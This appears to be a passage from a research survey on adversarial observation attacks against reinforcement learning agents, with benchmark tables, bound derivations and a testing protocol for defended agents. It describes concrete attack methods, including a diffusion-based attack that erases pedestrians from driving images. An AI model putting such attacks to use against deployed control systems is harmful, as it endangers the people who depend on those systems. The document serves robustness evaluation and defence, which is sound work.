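### Newer victims and newer attacks

Recent papers have changed the victims as much as the attacks. *SEBA* (Huang et al., 2025) attacks simulated robots whose observations are camera images, a task that combines the large observations of Atari with continuous actions. The attack needs no access to the victim's network. It trains a critic on attacked episodes and uses it to train a second network that generates perturbations. A third network learns to predict what happens next, so the attacker can train partly on predicted episodes.

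On a running task called Cheetah Run, this attack reduced the average reward to 1.6, compared with 150.7 for projected gradient descent using the victim's gradients. This attack was also the strongest on the other four robot tasks. So a learned attack can succeed on images without the victim's gradients if it has a better way to train than SA-RL's direct trial and error. Huang and colleagues tested their own adaptations of SA-RL and PA-AD, which used the same type of generator as their attack, rather than the original methods.

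The Atari results in *SEBA* are better evidence for PA-AD than the original paper's results, because Huang and colleagues had no reason to favour it. PA-AD did more damage to PPO agents than their own attack did. Papers in this field nearly always rank their own attack first, so exceptions are more convincing. Another exception is the PA-AD paper's HalfCheetah result, where SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD.

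*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a gradient-based attack on DreamerV3, an agent that chooses its actions from an internal summary of everything it has seen. Before the test, the attack searches for perturbations that make the victim's critic predict a low return, and extracts the 32 patterns that best describe them. During the test, it adjusts only the strengths of those patterns, instead of all 12,288 pixel values, and changes them gradually from frame to frame.

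On a walking task with ε = 24/255, the victim's average reward was 952 without an attack. The action-difference attack reduced it by 1.8% and the new attack by 26.1%. A universal perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every frame, reduced it by 23.3%, or 89% as much as the new attack. Against this victim, pushing steadily in one direction seems to matter far more than finding the best perturbation for each frame. This also fits the weakness of the action-difference attack against PPO victims with memory.

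Wang and colleagues report that their attack beat five earlier ones, including PA-AD. This is weak evidence that gradient-based attacks now outperform learned ones, because Wang and colleagues limited every attack to signals that it could differentiate through the victim. PA-AD normally discovers delayed consequences by learning from the rewards that the victim receives.

Many recent comparisons leave out learned attacks. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing agents, provides three gradient-based attacks and no learned ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests its HalfCheetah agents against random noise and two gradient-based attacks. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks teams of agents, also uses only random and gradient-based attacks as baselines. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its new attack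 on PPO victims with the action-difference attack in a driving task and with projected gradient descent in Pong. An agent that does well in such tests may still be vulnerable to an attacker that plans ahead.

The same gap appears in work on teams of agents that must obey safety limits. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) falsified the observations of only some agents in a team. Their MinMax attack uses a critic to choose harmful actions for these agents, assuming their teammates will try to limit the damage. It then searches for observations that produce those actions. They compared it with random noise, the action-difference attack and two simpler critic-based attacks, but not with SA-RL or PA-AD.

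They aimed to raise the team's safety cost, a running total of its safety violations, without lowering its reward. In one test, they attacked three of the six agents that control a simulated robot hand. Random noise and the action-difference attack caused no violations in a victim that had none in normal operation, while a critic-based attack raised its safety cost to 18.6 and MinMax raised it to 21.4. For another victim, whose normal cost was 66.1, MinMax raised the cost to 129.8 and random noise raised it about as much, to 128.8.

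The attacks rank very differently by loss of reward. With three agents compromised, random noise reduced the team's reward by 3% to 8%, more than the action-difference attack did against any of the four victims. The critic-based attacks mostly left the reward unchanged or slightly higher, as Zhu and colleagues intended. An attack's rank on safety violations is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on loss of return.

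Against one victim with two or three compromised agents, MinMax was most effective at a budget of about ε = 0.06. An optimal attack could not become weaker as the budget grows, so at larger budgets either the gradient search missed better perturbations or the one-step objective favoured actions that did less harm over the whole episode. A learned attack trained on the same safety cost could show how much more damage those budgets allow.

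## Testing agents that were trained to resist attack

When a defended agent keeps its return under attack, either the defence works or the attack is too weak to break it. An experimenter who runs only one attack can't tell which, because the same agent can look immune under one attack and fail completely under another.

### Three defended versions of Ant

Sun and colleagues attacked PPO agents that control Ant, the four-legged robot, after three kinds of robust training.

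SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to PPO's objective. The penalty grows with how far the agent's action distribution could shift if the agent received a different observation within ε of the true one. A convex relaxation bounds this shift for all permitted observations at once, so the penalty doesn't depend on a gradient search finding the worst one.

ATLA-PPO (alternating training with learned adversaries), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, trains an SA-RL attacker alongside the agent. Training alternates between the agent and the attacker, updating one while the other stays fixed. The version in this test also has an LSTM for memory and a smoothness penalty similar to SA-PPO's. PA-ATLA-PPO, from Sun and colleagues, alternates in the same way but trains the agent against PA-AD.

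The table shows average undiscounted reward over 50 episodes at ε = 0.15, with the undefended agent for comparison.

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
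| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The SA-PPO agent earns 370 more reward under the action-difference attack than without an attack. The gain is about four standard errors, so it is probably real, which means that the agent's ordinary policy was not the best available. Robust Sarsa reduces the same agent's reward by 21%, SA-RL by 41% and PA-AD by 130%, so an experimenter who tried only the action-difference attack would wrongly conclude that nothing could hurt the agent. That attack is an especially poor test of SA-PPO because the agent's training penalised the same quantity that the attack maximises.

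Whether the defences look different also depends on the attack. Under Robust Sarsa, the three defended agents lose 21%, 23% and 25%, which are too close to separate given the variation between episodes. Under PA-AD, they lose 130%, 96% and 45%.

Testing many attacks doesn't guarantee that the worst one is among them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest reward that each agent earned under six types of attack, which included hundreds of separately trained attackers. For the ATLA agent on Ant, that figure was 3,765. PA-AD, a type of attack they had not tried, reduced the agent's reward to 220.

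A defence may also work best against the attack used in training. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent, which was trained against PA-AD, scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL. Of the 12 defended agents, three on each of four robots, it was the only one for which PA-AD was not the most damaging attack.

Sun and colleagues rank the agents by their average reward across the five attacks, which can hide a weakness. On Walker2d, the SA-PPO agent averages 3,259 and the ATLA agent 3,178, but SA-PPO's lowest reward is 1,042 and ATLA's is 1,224. The lowest reward matters more because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Adding another weak attack to the test also raises the average.

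### How much smoothness guarantees

The penalty in SA-PPO has a theoretical basis in the link, mentioned earlier, between a smooth policy and a limited loss.

Let α be the largest total-variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) for any state s and any ŝ within ε of it. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one action distribution into the other. Let every reward lie between −R and R, so that every return, and every Q-value, lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). Let D be the largest loss that an attack χ causes from any state. The loss from one state splits into two sums over the victim's actions:

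V(s) − V(s; χ) = Σ [π(a | s) − π(a | ŝ)] Q(s, a) + Σ π(a | ŝ) [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a; χ)].

The first sum is the cost of acting on one false observation. At most α of the probability moves, and moving it can cost no more than the full range of Q-values, so this sum is at most 2Rα/(1 − γ). The second sum is the cost of the attacks that follow. Its two Q-values share the same immediate reward and differ only from the next step on, so it is at most γD. Together,

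D ≤ 2Rα/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ 2Rα/(1 − γ)².

The bound of Russo and Proutiere given earlier reduces to this one when V_max has its largest possible value, R/(1 − γ).

Since returns lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), no attack can cause a loss greater than 2R/(1 − γ). The smoothness bound is lower than this only if α < 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.99 means that the attacker cannot move even 1% of the probability in any state. For a PPO agent that draws a motor command from a normal distribution, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to shifting the mean by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. Sun and colleagues ran their robots without sampling, so any change in the action, however slight, gives α = 1 and a bound 100 times the largest possible loss.

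A victim with a small α can still be unsafe. Suppose a victim earns 1 at every step until it slips, and −1 at the slip and every step afterwards. It never slips without an attack, but false observations give it a 1% chance of slipping at each step. At γ = 0.99, its return is 100 without the attack and about −0.5 under it, a loss of about 100.5. The bound allows a loss of 200.

Theorem 5 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues is a similar bound with a slightly smaller constant:

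D ≤ 2R[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]α.

The constant in Theorem 5 is about 1% smaller than the one derived above at γ = 0.99, and 9% smaller at γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9 and a slip chance of 0.001, the slipping victim's return falls from 10 to about 9.802, a loss of 0.198. The bound derived above allows a loss of 0.2, but Theorem 5 allows at most 0.182, so its constant is a little too small. The 1 in the theorem's brackets should apparently be 1/(1 − γ), which would make the two bounds identical.

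The correction hardly affects SA-PPO. A lower α still lowers the upper bound on the damage from any attack within the budget, but the bound is usually far too high to predict a robot's reward under attack. Smoothing also has a limited effect in practice. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalty on Hopper in steps, but no setting made the agent as robust as their ATLA agents. At the strongest setting, the agent earned a reward of 1,436 without any attack, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO agent in their main comparison.

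### Why memory can help

A victim that remembers earlier observations can use them to narrow down its true state. Suppose it walks along a corridor of numbered cells, and the attacker may shift its reported position by one cell. The victim sees 5, so it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. It steps right, which puts it in 5, 6 or 7. If it now sees 5 again, it must be in 5 or 6, and if it sees 7, it must be in 6 or 7. Only a report of 6 leaves all three possibilities open. An attacker who wants to keep the victim uncertain therefore has to keep its false reports consistent with one another, which leaves it fewer useful reports than it would have against a victim without memory.

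In their gridworld with traps, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept the optimal attack fixed and used a standard planner to find a controller that responds to it. The controller had just eight internal memory states and earned close to the full reward under that attack. A new attack designed for this controller might reduce its reward further, which is why ATLA keeps retraining the attacker.

Their robot experiments separate the contributions of memory, learned attackers and smoothing. They trained 21 agents with each method, attacked all of them, and reported results for the agent with median robustness. The table shows that agent's lowest average reward across the six types of attack.

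| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| PPO trained on critic-based attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

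Memory alone helps little here, but it helps on all four robots when combined with ATLA. This makes sense because an agent must encounter false observations in training before it can learn which combinations are unreliable.

Agents trained on the critic-based attacks proposed by Pattanaik and colleagues do worse than ordinary PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, ATLA needs the smoothness penalty to work well. SA-RL has so many coordinates to perturb there that it may be too weak an attack for the agent to learn much from, which would fit the better results of PA-ATLA.

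### The cost in ordinary performance

A victim that loses nothing under attack can still earn a low return. In the three-state loop described earlier, the victim that always chooses correctly earns 100 without attack and 0 under the optimal attack. A victim that flips a coin in every state earns 50 in both cases, because false observations can't change its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this kind of task to prove that when each policy faces its own optimal attacker, some tasks have no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

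Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that in most practical tasks, unlike the loop, one policy is optimal both with and without attacks. This holds if the attacker can only show observations that call for the same best action as the true state. The loop breaks this condition because the attacker can show a state with a different best action. A walking robot probably never meets the condition exactly, because its best motor command changes slightly with every change in its joint angles.

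They then found that training usually does not produce such a policy. They compared ordinary PPO, PPO trained against the strongest attacker available, and their own method, BAR-PPO. In their main comparison, they trained 17 agents per method and reported median performance. Each cell gives the reward without attack, followed by the lowest reward under six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the strongest attacker | BAR-PPO |
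|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081, 79 | 2,101, 1,001 | 3,684, 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662, 336 | 2,095, 1,270 | 4,732, 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048, −213 | 1,412, 1,079 | 4,837, 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381, −3,107 | 1,709, 1,648 | 5,024, 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker reduces ordinary reward by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how such training changes the objective. Good but fragile policies now score very badly, so an agent that improves in small steps can't get past them to a better robust policy, and it gets stuck at one that is safe but poor. In a small example task, this happened from about a third of starting policies.

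BAR-PPO replaces the strongest attacker with one that only tries to change the agent's action distribution as much as possible, and mixes in some ordinary training. The action-difference attack has the same objective, and it did no harm to the SA-PPO agent on Ant. An attack that is poor for testing agents can therefore still be useful for training them. Mixing ordinary training into the version with the strongest attacker did not work nearly as well, and the resulting agent's lowest reward on Ant was 1,185.

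The Ant results also show why percentage loss is a poor measure of a defence. The agent trained against the strongest attacker loses less than 4% of its reward, while the BAR-PPO agent loses 44% but still earns 1,177 more under its worst attack.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) also weakens the training attacker, but by a different amount in each situation. Its example is a narrow bridge the agent must cross. The agent can learn to recover from a large perturbation on open ground, but the same perturbation on the bridge makes crossing impossible, so the agent learns nothing from it. The method therefore requires each attack to leave attainable the return under the worst attack plus a fixed share of the gap between that and the return without attack. If the agent could earn 100 from some state without attack and 20 under the worst attack, a share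 of 0.6 means the attack must leave 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 attainable.

To apply this rule, the trainer learns a critic that takes the perturbation size as an input. At each step, the trainer checks 40 candidate sizes to find the largest that satisfies the rule, then draws the actual size at random from a distribution based on it. The experiment took a HalfCheetah agent trained with SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour, and fine-tuned it for 30 million steps. A share of 0.6 gave the best results across a range of perturbation sizes. Agents trained at one fixed size resisted mainly that size. Agents trained at random sizes did better, but not as well as those trained with the new method. These results come from one robot and three seeds, and they may well overstate the agents' robustness because the test didn't include learned attacks.

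### Is a small ε a small change?

All these defences assume that the attacker stays within ε of the true state. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, argues that this is the wrong limit for images. In its driving example, a camera shows pedestrians at a crossing. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 15/255 covers the picture in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are. The paper's attack, SHIFT, can erase them and still produce a natural-looking street.

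Euclidean distance can be a poor measure of how much a change affects what an image means. Suppose a simple Pong screen shows the ball as a white square of 3 × 3 pixels on a black background of 84 × 84. Erasing the ball changes nine pixels by the full brightness of 1, which is a Euclidean distance of 3. Adding noise of 15/255 to every pixel is a larger change, with a distance of about 4.9, but it leaves the ball easy to see. A per-pixel budget of 15/255 allows the noise and forbids erasing the ball.

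SHIFT replaces the ε-ball with conditions on what the image shows. The false image should be close to a state the environment could produce, but differ in meaning from the true image. It should also plausibly follow what the victim has just seen. The SHIFT-O version follows the real history but changes a detail, such as the pedestrians. The SHIFT-I version invents a consistent but false history, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

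Both versions use a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. The attacker trains it on normal episodes, then steers it towards images that make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network keeps the images realistic. The steering uses the victim's ordinary Q-values, so the attack does not plan ahead as SA-RL and PA-AD do. It still reportedly reduces reward by more than 50% in several environments and breaks every defence tested, including some that had withstood PA-AD by first cleaning the image with a diffusion model. Such a defence can remove noise, but it has no obvious way to restore a pedestrian that the attack has removed from a realistic image.

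SHIFT needs more access than most attacks. The attacker knows the victim's policy and defences and can practise in a clean copy of the environment. Its perturbations may also be very large by any ordinary distance measure, so its damage shouldn't appear in the same column as that of attacks limited to ε = 1/255. For sensors that output a few numbers, such as joint angles, the ε-ball remains a reasonable model of measurement error.

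### Reporting the strongest attack

No single attack is enough to test an agent, even within the ε-ball. Li and colleagues attacked 20 agents, covering five training methods on each of four robots. PA-AD left the lowest reward for ten of them, SA-RL for seven and Robust Sarsa for three. Robust Sarsa's margin was clearly larger than sampling error for only one, the Hopper agent trained with BAR-PPO, which kept a reward of 1,340 under Robust Sarsa and 1,728 under SA-RL. Testing with PA-AD alone would have overstated the robustness of the undefended Hopper agent, which kept 823 under PA-AD but 79 under SA-RL.

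The same defence can also give very different results in different papers. An SA-PPO agent on Ant earned −1,296 under PA-AD in Sun and colleagues' test, while another earned 2,355 in Li and colleagues' test with the same ε. The agents came from different training runs, and the later one also earned about 1,000 more without attack. PA-AD may also have searched less thoroughly in one of the tests. A robustness score therefore applies to the agents and attackers tested, not to the training method in general.

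The protocol set out earlier for seeds, tuning and separate test episodes applies to defended agents too. Within it, a reasonable test has these steps:

1. Keep every victim trained with each method, including those that turn out fragile.
2. Attack each victim with random noise, the one-step gradient-based attacks that suit its actions, and Robust Sarsa if those actions are continuous.
3. Train SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against each victim. If a victim trained against one of these attacks, make sure that the other gets an equally careful search.
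4. Record the largest loss for each victim, and only then average over victims.

In the last step, it matters whether averaging over victims comes before or after choosing the strongest attack. Suppose one attack reduces victim A's return by 50 points and victim B's by 10, and another reduces A's by 10 and B's by 50. Each attack reduces return by 30 points on average, but an attacker who picks the stronger one for each victim reduces it by 50.

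The result is still only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The experimenter should also report the return with and without the attack, so that readers can tell a robust agent from one that earned little return even without an attack.

A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the damage that any permitted attack can do. The simplest certificates concern single actions. The two-action victim used earlier has a score of z = 4x₁ − 6x₂ and prefers action A whenever z is positive. At the state (0.50, 0.20), with a budget of 0.05 per coordinate, z must lie between 0.3 and 1.3. Because z stays positive, no attack within this budget can change the preferred action, and there is no need to search for one.

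For a neural network, interval bound propagation carries such ranges through layer by layer. The final range contains every output that an attacker could cause, but it may be far too wide. For example, if two hidden units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. A certificate can therefore fail even when no attack exists. RADIAL, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, uses these ranges as a training penalty. Its Ant agent kept 2,364 under the worst attack and its Walker2d agent only 426, so training with certified ranges does not by itself produce a robust agent.

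If the certificate proves that the attack cannot change the victim's action at any step of an episode, the episode runs as it would without an attack, and the loss is zero. Zhang and colleagues gave a proof of this kind for their Pong agent. If the certificate covers only some states of a small task, the experimenter can repeat the value calculation for the optimal attack and let the attacker choose any action that the certificate does not rule out. This gives the attacker at least as many options as it really has, so the calculation gives a guaranteed minimum return.

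The true worst-case return lies between that guaranteed minimum and the lowest return that any attack achieved. When the two are close, the experimenter can stop looking for stronger attacks. They are usually far apart for robots with continuous actions, because nearly every perturbation changes the action a little and the smoothness bound is too loose at γ = 0.99. These guarantees apply only to perturbations within ε, so none of them rules out an attack like SHIFT.
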